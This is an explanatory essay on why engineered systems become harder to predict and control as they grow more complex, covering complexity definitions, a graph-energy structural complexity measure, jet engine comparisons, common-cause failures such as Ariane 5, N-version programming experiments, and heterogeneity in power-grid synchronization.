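# Why engineered systems become harder to predict and control as they grow more complex

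## What makes an engineered system complex

An engineered system is a set of parts that people have put together to do a job, such as a power grid, an aircraft, a data centre or a fleet of driverless taxis. Engineers widely hold that such systems get harder to predict and control as they grow more complex. This claim is difficult to test because "complex" has no agreed meaning and "prediction" covers several different tasks. The example of a house with a heater is enough to clear up most of this ambiguity.

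### One room, then two

Consider a room with an electric heater and a thermostat. Each is a *component*, a part that people design, build or model as a unit. What counts as one component is partly a choice. Someone repairing the heater, for example, would count its fan and fuse separately. Two components *interact* when a change in one directly changes what the other does. Suppose the thermostat switches the heater on at 20 °C and off at 21 °C, and the room warms by 1 °C every ten minutes with the heater on and cools by 0.5 °C every ten minutes with it off. The temperature then repeatedly rises for ten minutes and falls for twenty.

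At 20.5 °C, the room may be warming with the heater on or cooling with it off, so predicting what happens next requires knowing both the temperature and whether the heater is on. Together these make up the system's *state*, the values that, along with future inputs, determine what the system does next. The thermostat is a *controller*, the part that measures a system and acts on it to keep it near a goal. It works by *feedback*, which means that the system's output (here the temperature) affects its later input (the heat). FBSwiki's *Introduction*, part of the companion site to a control textbook by Karl Åström and Richard Murray, describes the basic loop as sensing, computation and actuation, the last being the step that acts on the world.

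Ten identical heaters, each with its own switch, complicate the system very little because their effect on the room depends only on how many are on, which gives eleven cases. Engineering X's *Concepts and definitions in Systems*, guidance from a programme of the UK's Royal Academy of Engineering, rates a large system of similar, well-understood parts as low in complexity for much the same reason. Ten heaters that all differ in power give up to 1,024 cases, because it also matters which ones are on. *Heterogeneity* is how much components differ in type, technology, speed and settings. Heterogeneity can also be useful. A power cut stops every electric heater at once, which is a *common-cause failure* (several components failing for one shared reason), but a gas heater may keep working.

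If a door opens to a second room with its own heater and thermostat, each thermostat measures a temperature that depends partly on the other room's heater, so predicting either room's temperature requires accounting for both rooms. If one heater fails, the other runs longer to warm both rooms. If it then overheats and shuts off, the result is a small *cascade*, a sequence in which each failure or overload causes further ones.

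A system with n components has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is one pair for two components, ten for five, and 4,950 for a hundred. *Interaction density* is the share of those pairs that affect each other directly. Systems with the same density can still differ in their *interaction pattern*, which is which components affect which. For example, a house with five rooms in a row and a house with four rooms around a central hall both have doors between four of the ten possible pairs, so each has a density of 0.4. A draught has to pass through four doors to get from one end of the row to the other, but it can get between any two rooms in the house with the hall by passing through at most two.

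The last example returns to the single room, with the sensor now buried in a wall so that its reading lags the room temperature by ten minutes. This adds no components or connections, but the room is already at 22 °C when the reading reaches 21 °C, and at 19.5 °C when the reading falls to 20 °C. The swing in room temperature widens from 1 °C to 2.5 °C, and a full cycle takes 75 minutes instead of 30. The state also grows, because predicting what happens next now requires the last ten minutes of temperatures.

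Delay makes it harder for a thermostat to control temperature, but it can also give people time to repair a fault. A stone house takes many hours to get cold after the heater fails, so somebody will notice in time, while a caravan may get cold in one. Engineers use the term *tight coupling* when links have so little slack or delay that a disturbance spreads before anyone can step in.

### Prediction and control

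The exact course of events in a system, its average behavior and the chance of a disaster are separate things to predict, and one can be easy to predict even when another is impossible. In a house, for example, no one can predict the kitchen temperature at 3:40 next Tuesday, because it depends on who opens which door. The winter's heating bill is fairly easy to estimate from last year's. The chance that a pipe will freeze and burst is harder to estimate, because one house's records contain few such cases or none.

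In *Science and Complexity* (1948), the American mathematician Warren Weaver used a billiard table to explain the difference between predicting exact paths and predicting averages. One can calculate the path of a single ball using nineteenth-century mechanics. With ten or fifteen balls, the theory still applies, but the calculations become unmanageable. With millions of balls, the problem gets easier again if one needs only averages, such as how many balls hit a stretch of rail each second. Life insurers rely on the same effect when they predict how many customers will die in a year, which they can do well without knowing when any particular customer will die.

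Weaver called this *disorganised complexity*. The averages hold only while the balls move in a disordered way. If they start in a row and move along parallel paths perpendicular to it, they never collide. Weaver used the term *organised complexity* for problems in which many factors hang together as a whole, and argued that neither the old mechanics nor statistics would be enough to solve them. His examples came mostly from biology and economics, such as what the price of wheat depends on. Engineered systems belong in this category almost by definition, because designers arrange their components on purpose. In *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, Alderson and Doyle (2010) point out that even a small random rearrangement of such systems tends to destroy the features that matter most.

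Control, unlike prediction, means keeping a chosen property near a goal. *ECE 486 Control Systems*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Illinois, gives the example of a thermostat that keeps a house at the desired temperature despite opening doors, changing weather and a varying number of people indoors. Nobody has to forecast any of these, so control can succeed where exact prediction is hopeless. Control can also fail when prediction is excellent, as when a hard frost is forecast accurately but the heater is too weak to keep the house warm.

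A controller usually provides *robustness*, the persistence of a stated property under a stated set of disturbances. Its absence is *fragility*. Alderson and Doyle insist that anyone who uses these words must name the property and the disturbances. The temperature of the house is robust to an open door but fragile to a blown fuse, so calling the whole house robust tells one very little.

### Complicated or complex

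Many engineers use "complex" to mean more than intricate. *A Complexity Primer for Systems Engineers* (Sheard, Cook and colleagues, 2015), published by the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), calls a system *complicated* if its parts interact in fixed ways, however many parts it has, and gives a car as an example. Engineers can divide such a system on paper until each piece is simple enough to design, then put the pieces back together. *Complexity*, an article by Adcock, Sillitto and Sheard in the online *Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge*, borrows the example of a watch, which has many elements with fixed relations between them and stops if someone removes a key one. The primer reserves *complex* for systems such as transport networks, whose parts act on their own and together produce patterns that do not show up in any part studied alone.

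The line between complicated and complex systems is less firm than these examples suggest. The primer says complicated systems may behave unpredictably, whereas Oosthuizen, Beale and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity in the Context of Systems Engineering*, describe them as predictable. They used GPT-4o to summarise 121 papers from INCOSE's journal and symposium, had experts check the output, and defined complexity as "the degree of difficulty in accurately predicting the future behavior of a system".

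If complexity is defined as difficulty of prediction, then complex systems are hard to predict by definition, and no evidence could count against the claim. A testable version of the claim must define complexity by features that someone can count or measure before trying to predict the system's behavior.

The labels also have no standard meanings. Sutherland, Beale and colleagues (2025), in *Managing Variations in Meaning*, broke a sample of published definitions into their elements and found no two alike. One, from a US Department of Defense research programme, is based entirely on behaviour. Another, from MIT's Engineering Systems Division, is based on how hard the system is to describe, predict, manage or change. The researchers advise engineers to state a definition at the start and keep to it.

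### Kinds of complexity

Classifications of complexity overlap more than their labels suggest. Alderson and Doyle accept that complexity has no generally agreed definition, but list three dimensions: a large or diverse set of components, the complexity of the connections and interactions between them, and the complexity of the resulting behaviour. Sarah Sheard and Ali Mostashari's typology from around 2010, summarised by Adcock and colleagues, divides complexity into structural, dynamic and socio-political kinds. The dynamic kind covers both a system's short-term behaviour and its evolution over the years. *Structural Complexity* (Sinha, Omer and de Weck, 2013) also has structural and dynamic kinds, and adds an organisational kind for the development process and the team.

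The schemes differ in how they classify the variety of components. *Structural Complexity Quantification for Engineered Complex Systems and Implications on System Architecture* (Sinha and de Weck, 2013) includes it in structural complexity, using a formula that sums the complexity of the individual components, then adds a term for the connections and their arrangement. Alderson and Doyle instead treat components and connections separately.

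| Where the difficulty comes from | Alderson and Doyle | Sinha and colleagues | Sheard and Mostashari | Term from here on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number and variety of components | Separate dimension | Structural | Structural | Technical |
| Number and pattern of interactions | Separate dimension | Structural | Structural | Structural |
| Behaviour and change over time | Separate dimension | Dynamic | Dynamic | Dynamic |
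| People and organisations | Set aside | Organisational | Socio-political | No separate term |

From here on, *technical complexity* means difficulty that comes from the number and variety of components. *Structural complexity* means difficulty that comes from the number and pattern of interactions, and *dynamic complexity* means difficulty that comes from how the system's state, and the system itself, change over time. Operators count as components when they act on the system.

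It is useful to treat variety and connections separately because either can be reduced without the other. A landlord can replace ten models of heater with one and leave every door open, or shut the doors and keep the ten models, and there is no reason to expect the same benefit from both. In real systems, the kinds of complexity tend to increase together, as Sinha and colleagues note of their own three. A large system that fails more often than a small one usually has more components, connections and delays, so it is hard to tell from failure rates alone which of these caused the extra failures.

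### Changing relationships and missing knowledge

A further distinction, which applies to all of these, is whether more study would help. *Large-scale Complex IT Systems* (Sommerville, Cliff and colleagues, 2011) starts with the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index fell by more than 600 points in about ten minutes and then recovered most of the loss within minutes. The official inquiry identified the trigger as a single, unusually urgent sale of futures contracts worth $4.1 billion, which interacted with high-speed trading programs. The paper attributes the crash to independently managed programs that together produced conditions none of their owners or developers had foreseen, rather than to software bugs.

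*Inherent complexity* is difficulty that comes from changing relationships between components. For example, component A may check the work of component B, check less as B proves reliable, and then check more strictly than it did at first after B fails. How A and B interact therefore depends on their history in use, which designers don't have when they design the system. *Epistemic complexity* comes from not knowing enough about the relationships, which may be fixed and in principle understandable but too numerous for anyone to work through with the tools available.

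A house with forty unlabelled fuses is epistemically complex because nobody knows which circuit each fuse protects. Someone with a circuit tester could map them in an afternoon, but the map would soon be useless if the tenants rewired the house every week. Adcock and colleagues draw a related distinction between objective complexity, which remains however much an observer knows, and subjective complexity, which depends on the observer.

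Sommerville and colleagues also say that complex systems are non-deterministic, which seems too strong. A's rule for trusting B might be definite, and someone who knew the rule and B's record could work out the next check exactly. Some of the unpredictability that looks inherent may come from ignorance of how the relationships change. Even so, knowledge that engineers gather at design time goes out of date once relationships shift. When rival firms own the components and guard their information, as in the stock market, no single engineer can gather that knowledge in the first place. Sommerville and colleagues call such an assembly a *coalition of systems*, and it has no overall designer.

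### The claim to test

The belief that complexity makes systems harder to manage comes from several sources besides Weaver's article. The British cybernetician Ross Ashby argued in the 1950s that a controller's responses must be at least as varied as the disturbances it has to counter. In 1962 the American social scientist Herbert Simon argued that lasting complex systems tend to consist of nearly separate modules. Later engineers turned these ideas into a general rule, and Sommerville and colleagues consider it inevitable that larger systems will be harder to understand and predict. But the ten identical heaters show that size alone need not make a system less predictable, and averages can still be predicted for the millions of balls on Weaver's table.

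Other things being equal, an engineered system tends to become harder to predict and control as the number and variety of its components grow, as more of them affect each other directly, and as its behaviour depends more on delays, its history and changes to the system itself. Evidence could contradict this claim, but anyone testing it has to specify which kind of prediction is meant, or which property the controller is supposed to maintain and against which disturbances.

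Sheard and colleagues argue more cautiously that rising diversity, connectivity, interactivity or adaptivity makes it riskier to rely on simple methods and simplifying assumptions. They add that variety inside a system can make it easier to control. Alderson and Doyle go further, arguing that most of the complexity in highly organised systems is there to make them robust. If they are right, the condition "other things being equal" is hard to satisfy, because engineers seldom add a sensor, a backup or a second heater without changing anything else.

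## How structural complexity is measured

Engineers have proposed many ways to calculate a system's complexity from its design, but the results rarely agree, according to *So You Think Your System Is Complex?* (2021). Sinha and de Weck's measure is useful to examine in detail because it separately scores the components, the links between them and the arrangement of those links, and because other researchers have adapted it and tested parts of it.

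### The formula

The measure has three terms:

C = C1 + C2 × C3

C1 is the sum of the components' individual complexity scores. Experts score each component from 0 to 5, or derive the score from its technology readiness level, a standard scale of technological maturity. With the derived score, an unproven part scores high and a well-tried one close to zero. Ten identical heaters add as much to C1 as ten different ones of equal complexity, so C1 reflects the number of components better than their variety.

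C2 adds up the complexity of the interfaces, the direct links between pairs of components. A link that carries mechanical load, fluid and control signals scores higher than a simple bolted joint.

C3 depends on how the links are arranged. The calculation starts with a connection matrix, a square table with a row and a column for every component. Each entry is 1 if the two components affect each other directly and 0 otherwise. Any such matrix is a weighted sum of simple patterns, and the weights are called *singular values*. Their sum is the *graph energy*, a quantity from chemistry, and C3 is the graph energy divided by the number of components.

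The two five-room houses from the previous section have the same number of links, four doors each, but different graph energies. In the house with a central hall, the four outer rooms open only into the hall, so their rows in the matrix are identical. Two building blocks with a weight of 2 each are enough to rebuild that matrix, which gives the house a graph energy of 4. The house with its rooms in a row needs four building blocks, with weights of about 1.73, 1.73, 1 and 1, so its graph energy is about 5.46.

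In both houses the squares of the weights add up to 8, twice the number of doors. The number of links fixes that total, and their arrangement determines how many building blocks it is divided among. The more evenly it is divided, the higher the graph energy. Sinha and de Weck illustrate this with seven components and six links, which have a graph energy of 4.9 when arranged as a star around one hub and 6.83 when arranged as a branching tree.

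In *When is complex too complex?*, a lecture on the measure, De Weck (2016) calls designs centralised when C3 is below 1, hierarchical when it is between 1 and 2, and distributed when it is above 2. A design with a high score can still be modular, since complexity and modularity can rise together.

### A pump and two jet engines

Sinha and de Weck use a small pumping system as an example, with a controller, a pump, a valve, a filter and a motor. The controller and the pump each link to both the valve and the motor, and the filter links only to the valve. The system has five linked pairs and a graph energy of 5.6. If every component and every link scores 1, C1 is 5. C2 is 10, because the matrix records each link from both ends. C3 is 5.6 divided by 5, or 1.12, so C = 5 + 10 × 1.12 = 16.2.

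With more realistic scores, the controller gets 5, the motor 3, the pump 2, and the valve and filter 1 each, so C1 is 12. The link scores come from Sinha and colleagues, and two-way links count once in each direction. Five two-way mechanical links at 0.5 contribute 5, five one-way flows of fluid or energy at 1 contribute 5, and one two-way information link at 1 contributes 2. C2 is therefore 12, and C = 12 + 12 × 1.12 = 25.44.

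The same pump received scores of 16.2 and 25.44, so a single score means very little. Comparing the scores of two designs is meaningful only if the same people scored both on the same scale.

Sinha and de Weck compared two jet engines in this way, an older turbofan whose turbine drives the fan directly and a newer one with a gearbox in between.

| | Older engine | Geared engine | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
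| Components | 69 | 73 | +6% |
| Links | 269 | 361 | +34% |
| Components plus links | 338 | 434 | +28% |
| Graph energy | 104.4 | 123.3 | +18% |
| Graph energy per component (C3) | 1.51 | 1.69 | +12% |
| Structural complexity (C) | 548 | 767 | +40% |

The geared engine has only four more components, but it has many more links and a less centralised arrangement. These last two differences raise C2 × C3 by about half. C1 grows more slowly, so the total rises by 40%, compared with 28% for a simple count of parts and links.

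The researchers also calculated how removing each component would change the score. The parts that produce thrust contribute most to C1, whereas supporting systems such as lubrication, the accessory gearbox and the engine controls contribute most to the graph energy. An air cooler, a very simple part, could affect the whole system's score more than the high-pressure turbine rotor.

The 40% deserves some caution because it depends on how the engines were scored. Engineers who had worked on them scored the components, but every link got the same score for lack of data. De Weck later presented new figures of 351 and 499 for the two engines, a 42% rise based on the experts' most likely values. Using the average of the range they considered plausible, the rise was about 65%. The geared engine comes out as more complex either way.

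Measured complexity also depends on what counts as a component. According to a trade-press report that de Weck quotes, Pratt & Whitney's geared turbofan has about 800 parts, and about five of them, particularly the fan blades, caused production delays. An analysis with 73 components may not list those parts separately. Sinha and de Weck warn that treating a whole subsystem as one simple component will grossly underestimate the total complexity.

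### Does the score predict effort?

If the measure is valid, designs with higher scores should take more work. Sinha and de Weck first looked at published development costs for families of similar products, from hair dryers to satellites. Cost rose almost exactly as a power of complexity, but each family had only three data points. A power law has two adjustable numbers, so a close fit was easy to get, and they say the result is not statistically significant.

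In later experiments, volunteers built molecules from a picture and a ball-and-stick kit, and their build times included time spent fixing mistakes. In an early round with eight people, build time grew as complexity to the power 1.51, and Sinha and colleagues found an exponent of 1.69 with twelve people. The final version, which de Weck describes, had 17 people and 12 molecules of 3 to 46 atoms. Average build time grew as complexity to the power 1.48, so doubling the complexity multiplied the time by about 2.8.

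*Empirical Validation of Structural Complexity Metric and Complexity Management for Engineering Systems* (Sinha and de Weck, 2016) reports that the spread of build times also grew with complexity. De Weck puts the exponent for the standard deviation at 1.3. This is the closest the experiment comes to a finding about prediction. A forecast for a complex molecule will be off by more seconds than one for a simple molecule. But because 1.3 is less than 1.48, the exponent for average time, the spread shrinks as a share of the average, and in that sense the bigger jobs were slightly easier to forecast.

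It is hard to tell how much the arrangement of the bonds mattered. Every atom and every bond got the same score, so C mostly tracked size, growing as the number of atoms to the power 1.08. Three of the molecules had 12 atoms and 11 bonds in different arrangements, but their values of C ranged only from 3.4 to 4.0. A count of atoms would probably have predicted the build times almost as well.

*Measuring Complexity at the Requirements Stage* (Vierlboeck, Pugliese and colleagues, 2026) compared several measures in a similar experiment. The researchers gave 23 participants ten tasks in random order, each requiring them to join virtual molecules into a larger assembly on a screen. Graph energy is a *spectral* measure, meaning that it is calculated from the characteristic values of a matrix. Graph energy and a closely related measure both had correlations above 0.95 with completion time, on a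 scale where 1 is a perfect match. Interaction density had no significant correlation with completion time.

These correlations look stronger than they are because they use the average completion time for each task, which removes the differences between people. The width of the reported error ranges is also consistent with a calculation on just eight tasks. The best measure explained about 62% of the variation in individual completion times, which is still a good result for a single number.

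Size is again a large part of the explanation. Graph energy explained 61% of the variation in times, but only 23% after the researchers divided it by the number of components. The number of loops in the assembly also had a correlation of 0.95 with time, so the experiment does not show that predicting how long this kind of work takes requires singular values.

Density could still be strongly related to time, because its correlation of −0.36 had a wide error range, from −0.85 to 0.46. Density would also be expected to do badly here, since a tree-shaped molecule with n atoms has a density of 2/n, which falls as molecules get bigger and take longer to build. Vierlboeck and colleagues are right that density is a poor guide to effort across assemblies of different sizes. Among designs with the same number of components, though, density is proportional to the number of links, so a fair test would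 have to hold size fixed.

### From molecules to machines

De Weck applies the finding about toy molecules to jet engines, which is a large extrapolation. With an exponent of about 1.5, a 42% increase in complexity implies a 69% increase in research and development cost.

Someone assembling a ball-and-stick model works alone for a few minutes, with finished parts and a picture that shows every link. Engine developers work in large teams and have to design the parts themselves, and much of their work is finding out which parts affect each other. They can therefore complete the connection matrix only as they do the work whose cost they wanted to predict with it.

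Boeing outsourced about 70% of the design and production of its 787 airliner, which entered service three years late. Sinha and de Weck argue that the company had a clear view only of the main modules, so it could not judge how complex the subsystems inside them were becoming. If they are right, Boeing could not have calculated C. This difficulty was epistemic, in the terms of the previous section, and C leaves it out because the score assumes a complete matrix.

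Vierlboeck and colleagues have a similar gap in their evidence. They want to apply their measures to requirements, the written statements of what a system must do, because a network of requirements can have the same shape as a molecule. But none of their participants worked with requirements, and the researchers acknowledge that the idea needs a direct test.

Studies of factory assembly provide evidence closer to real engineering. In *Assembly time modelling through connective complexity metrics* (2012), Mathieson, Wallace and Summers used connection patterns to predict assembly times. They fitted their models to ten systems and checked them on three others. *Empirical comparison of assembly complexity assessment approaches in manufacturing* (Capponi, Mastrogiacomo and Franceschini, 2024) describes Alkan's version of the Sinha and de Weck measure, which replaces the experts' scores with the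 time it takes to handle each part and join it to the others. It also reports that Verna and colleagues later found a relationship between this version of the score and product defects.

Larger assemblies with more links probably take more work to put together, and possibly disproportionately more. The evidence does not support any particular exponent for an aircraft programme. The exponent is unsettled even for molecules, since Vierlboeck and colleagues found that assembly time rose linearly with graph energy. They attributed the difference to how they weighted components and links.

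### Links and the pace of improvement

Links can also slow engineers down when they try to improve an existing design. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, analyse this with a simple model. A technology has n components, each with its own cost, and each component affects d components, counting itself. An attempt at improvement goes as follows:

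1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find all the components it affects.
3. Draw a new random cost for each of them.
4. Keep the new costs if their total is lower than before, and otherwise discard them all.

Links between components make improvements less likely. Suppose new costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and past improvements have brought every component's cost down to 0.1. An attempt to improve a component that affects only itself will succeed one time in ten. If the component also affects one other, the two new costs must add up to less than 0.2, which happens one time in fifty. If it affects two others, the chance is about one in 220.

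In the long run, cost falls in proportion to t^(−1/(γd)), where t is the number of attempts, γ is the difficulty of improving a single component, and d is the number of components each one affects, including itself. With γ = 1 and no links between components, d = 1 and doubling the number of attempts halves the cost. If each component affects two others, d = 3 and the same doubling cuts the cost by about a fifth, which is close to a typical figure from industrial cost records. Adding components delays the start of the long-run trend but does not change the exponent, so a thousand components that each affect two others eventually improve at the same rate as ten.

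In real designs, some components affect many others and some affect few. A component can improve when engineers redesign it or something that affects it, and the easiest way to improve it is the redesign that affects the fewest components. The whole technology improves only as fast as the component that is hardest to improve even in this way. Progress is fairly steady if several components are tied as the hardest, but if one is much harder than the rest, costs barely move for long periods and then drop suddenly. The pattern of links between components therefore affects both how fast and how predictable progress is.

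The model assumes that people try changes at random. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligent designer should do better, and that real improvements often come from changing the links between components, which the model holds fixed.

Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested an extended version of the model on 27 technologies whose performance had improved by 3% to 65% a year. They could find a connection matrix for only one technology with a known rate of improvement, so they used patents instead. They read 60 patents to find words, such as "undesirable" and "prevent", that tend to accompany descriptions of one part interfering with another. They then chose six keywords and counted them in each technology's patents.

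Technologies with fewer of these words improved faster. The correlation between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the count was 0.56, and one that strong would arise by chance about twice in a thousand times. This supports the direction the model predicts but leaves about two-thirds of the variation unexplained. The keywords are also a crude stand-in for links, because inventors complain about many kinds of problem. A technology that is hard to improve for other reasons might well have patents full of the same words.

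### Effort and behaviour

These results concern the work of building or improving a system, and none measures how hard a finished system is to predict in operation. A completed ball-and-stick model does not operate, so participants in the two experiments did not have to predict its behaviour.

The connection matrix also lacks most of the information needed for such a forecast. It records that a heater and a room affect each other, but not how strongly or after what delay. For example, burying the thermostat's sensor in the wall would slow its response but leave C unchanged, unless someone scored the slower link as more complex. Sinha's 2014 doctoral thesis, *Structural complexity and its implications for design of cyber-physical systems*, therefore proposes a separate measure of dynamic complexity.

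A system with a lower score can be more fragile. The house with the central hall has a lower graph energy than the house with its rooms in a row, but locking the hall cuts all four remaining rooms off from one another. In the other house, locking any one room leaves at least two others connected. Sinha and de Weck note that distributed designs, which score highest on their measure, may be more robust and reliable.

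## What differences between components do

The connection matrix in the previous section has the same entry for a link between two identical pumps as for a link between a pump and a computer. Real systems contain many links between different kinds of components. This is partly because, as Punzo, Tewari and colleagues (2020) point out in *Engineering Resilient Complex Systems*, engineers add new technologies to old ones over the years, so a mixture can build up without anyone choosing it. Such variety makes a system harder to predict, but it can also stop components from failing together, and in some networks it makes them easier to keep synchronized.

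### The cost to prediction

If all the components are alike, one model describes them all, and engineers can often simplify it further. In an alternating-current power grid, every generator has to run at the same frequency. A common model gives each generator two state variables, its angle and its speed, so a grid with 48 generators has 96 variables that all affect one another. If every generator has the same *damping* (the drag that makes oscillations die away), the equations for small disturbances separate into 48 pairs. Each pair describes one pattern of swinging across the grid, such as generators in the east swinging against those in the west, and an engineer can solve each pair separately.

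*Disorder-promoted stability* (Montanari, Zanin and Motter, 2026) shows that differences in damping add terms that connect these patterns. The engineer therefore has to solve for all 96 variables at once. A computer can do that easily, but the engineer now needs 48 damping values instead of one and can no longer use the shortcut that showed which pattern faded most slowly.

A greater variety of components also means more kinds of interface. With k types of component, there are k(k + 1)/2 kinds of pair, counting pairs of the same type. Three types give 6 and ten types give 55. An eleventh type adds eleven more, because it may have to work with each of the ten existing types and with other copies of itself. Some pairs combine a component trained on data with one that programmers wrote line by line. The formula gives an upper limit, since many types never interact. A shared standard can also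 reduce the work, because each type then has to fit only the standard.

A system is also harder to predict when its components respond at different speeds. Suppose a room has a fan heater that gives full heat within a minute and a radiator that takes half an hour to warm up. The fan heater switches on when the room cools to 20 °C, and the radiator at 19.5 °C. When someone opens a window, the fan heater starts first. The radiator starts later, and most of its heat may arrive after the window is shut. A forecast for the next minute can leave out the radiator, but one for the next half hour has to include both heaters and when each one started.

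Very large differences in speed can make forecasting easier. *Asymmetry underlies stability in power grids* (Molnar, Nishikawa and Motter, 2021) models what a grid does within about a second and treats its slower controls as constant. Forecasting is difficult when the fast and slow responses overlap. The dispute over the Iberian blackout of 2025 is partly about how inverters and conventional generators respond to the same disturbance.

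### Identical parts and shared causes

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight. It carried two inertial reference units, which measure how a rocket is turning and moving. They had identical hardware and software, and one stood by to take over if the other failed.

Ariane 5's active and standby guidance units were both running a routine left over from Ariane 4 that served no purpose after lift-off, according to the Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996). Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so a number in the routine grew too large for its 16 bits of storage. The software had no protection against this error, and its specification required a unit to shut down after any such error. The standby unit shut down first, and the active unit shut down for the same reason in the next 72-millisecond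 data cycle. The main computer then treated a diagnostic message from the active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

Neither unit was broken. The Inquiry Board traced the shutdown rule to a design culture that considered only random hardware failures. A spare unit helps with those, because a worn part in one unit does not wear out the other, but it does not help with a design fault that both units contain. Using an old routine in a new rocket also contributed to the accident, since the routine had worked on Ariane 4 and failed only on Ariane 5, which had a different trajectory.

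The cost of a shared cause is easy to calculate. Suppose each of two units fails once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are independent, both units fail together about once in a million uses. Now suppose a tenth of each unit's failures come from causes that stop both. Those causes alone stop both units once in 10,000 uses, which is a hundred times as often. If p is the chance that one unit fails and β is the share of its failures that have a common cause, then

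P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term is the larger one whenever β is more than about p, which here means one failure in a thousand.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two units fail together | Three units fail together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 90,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |

Once identical units share 10% of their failures, adding a third unit to a pair is almost useless. Cutting the shared portion to 1% makes a joint failure of two units about nine times rarer. This is one reason Alderson and Doyle call redundancy "a limited and blunt tool".

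### Programs written separately

Making the units different is an obvious way to reduce the shared part. In *N-version programming*, several teams each write a program to the same specification without consulting one another. All the versions run on the same input, and the system accepts the majority's answer. Airbus used a two-program variant to control the slats and flaps of its A310, and the system disconnected if the programs disagreed by too much.

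Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides, from simulated radar readings, whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more random inputs and compared the answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

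Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst got about 1% of the inputs wrong. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times the roughly 127 expected if they had failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four of the students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. The shared faults appeared at both universities, so being taught in the same classroom does not explain them.

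Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program has a one-in-ten chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on an easy one. Each program then fails once in 1,000 uses, and two programs fail together on one hard input in a hundred, or once in 10,000 uses. That is the same rate as in the earlier example, where a tenth of failures were shared, even though no programmer copied another and no single event disabled both programs.

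The experiment used one small problem, and the researchers warn that the result may not extend to others. They also say the result means that N-version programming is less reliable than the usual calculation suggests, not that it is useless. For the most critical systems, it is hard to establish how much less reliable it is. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that versions fail independently at the very low failure rates those systems require.

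Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment forty years later with programs written by AI (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of their 69 attempts passed the 200 entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake, which many programs made, was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

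Writing the programs in different languages gave little protection against shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 were pairs in which the two failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still helped, as the average program failed on 387 inputs and the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed on 131. However, much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, without which the average program would have failed on about 173 inputs. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, because voting removes a program's error only when neither of the other two programs shares it.

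### Unequal machines that stay in step

Nishikawa and Motter (2016) showed mathematically in *Symmetric States Requiring System Asymmetry* that some networks of oscillators can stay in step only if the oscillators differ. This is surprising because one might expect oscillators, such as generators, to stay at the same frequency most easily if they are identical.

One example is a row of three equal masses joined by two identical springs, where each mass has its own damping. An intermediate amount of damping works best, because too little lets a mass keep swinging and too much slows its return. Molnar and colleagues calculate that the row settles fastest with damping of 2.5, 3.2 and 1.5, from one end to the other. The two end masses need different damping even though they are identical and occupy equivalent positions, and either one can have the larger value.

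For generators, researchers measure stability with an exponent, λ. A small disturbance eventually shrinks roughly as e^(λt), so a more negative λ means a faster recovery. The predicted gains from unequal damping are modest in small systems:

| System | Best λ with equal damping | Best λ with unequal damping | Faster recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three generators in a laboratory | −1.46 | −1.67 | 14% |
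| Three-generator test grid | −8.69 | −9.41 | 8% |
| Four-generator example (equal damping required only for two matching machines) | −2.40 | −2.97 | 24% |

*Network experiment demonstrates converse symmetry breaking* (Molnar, Nishikawa and Motter, 2020) describes the laboratory system. The researchers connected three generators of the same model in a symmetrical circuit and adjusted the damping with friction brakes. They compared nearly equal damping values of 3.4, 3.6 and 3.5 with a setting that raised the third value to 5.0. The average exponents differed by about 0.165, close to the prediction for those settings. The researchers calculated the exponents from measured angles and system parameters rather than by timing recoveries, so the result depends partly on the mathematical model being right.

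Larger grids behave similarly in simulation. Molnar and colleagues found that the best unequal damping lowered λ by 0.66 more than the best equal damping in a model of a north-eastern part of the North American grid with 48 generators, and by 0.42 more in a model of the German grid with 69. With unequal damping, the simulated grids also returned to near their normal frequency more often after large disturbances. The grid layouts were realistic, but the data lacked some of the generators' properties, including damping, so the researchers filled the gaps with random numbers.

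Equal damping gave a more stable grid than the original, partly random mixture, and a carefully chosen mixture did better still. An engineer making small adjustments would probably miss the better mixture, because changing the damping in any fixed direction from the best equal value at first makes the grid less stable. The improvements lie along curved paths, and the researchers needed 200 runs of a computer search on each grid to find good settings.

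Differences do not always have to be chosen so carefully. In *Random heterogeneity outperforms design in network synchronization*, Zhang, Ocampo-Espindola and colleagues (2021) found that random differences of moderate size could keep oscillators in step where differences designed to preserve identical motion failed. In *Interpretable disorder-promoted synchronization and coherence in coupled laser networks*, Barioni, Montanari and Motter (2025) found that differences in frequency let lasers connected in a ring stay in step over a 23% wider range of connection strengths and an 89% wider range of delays.

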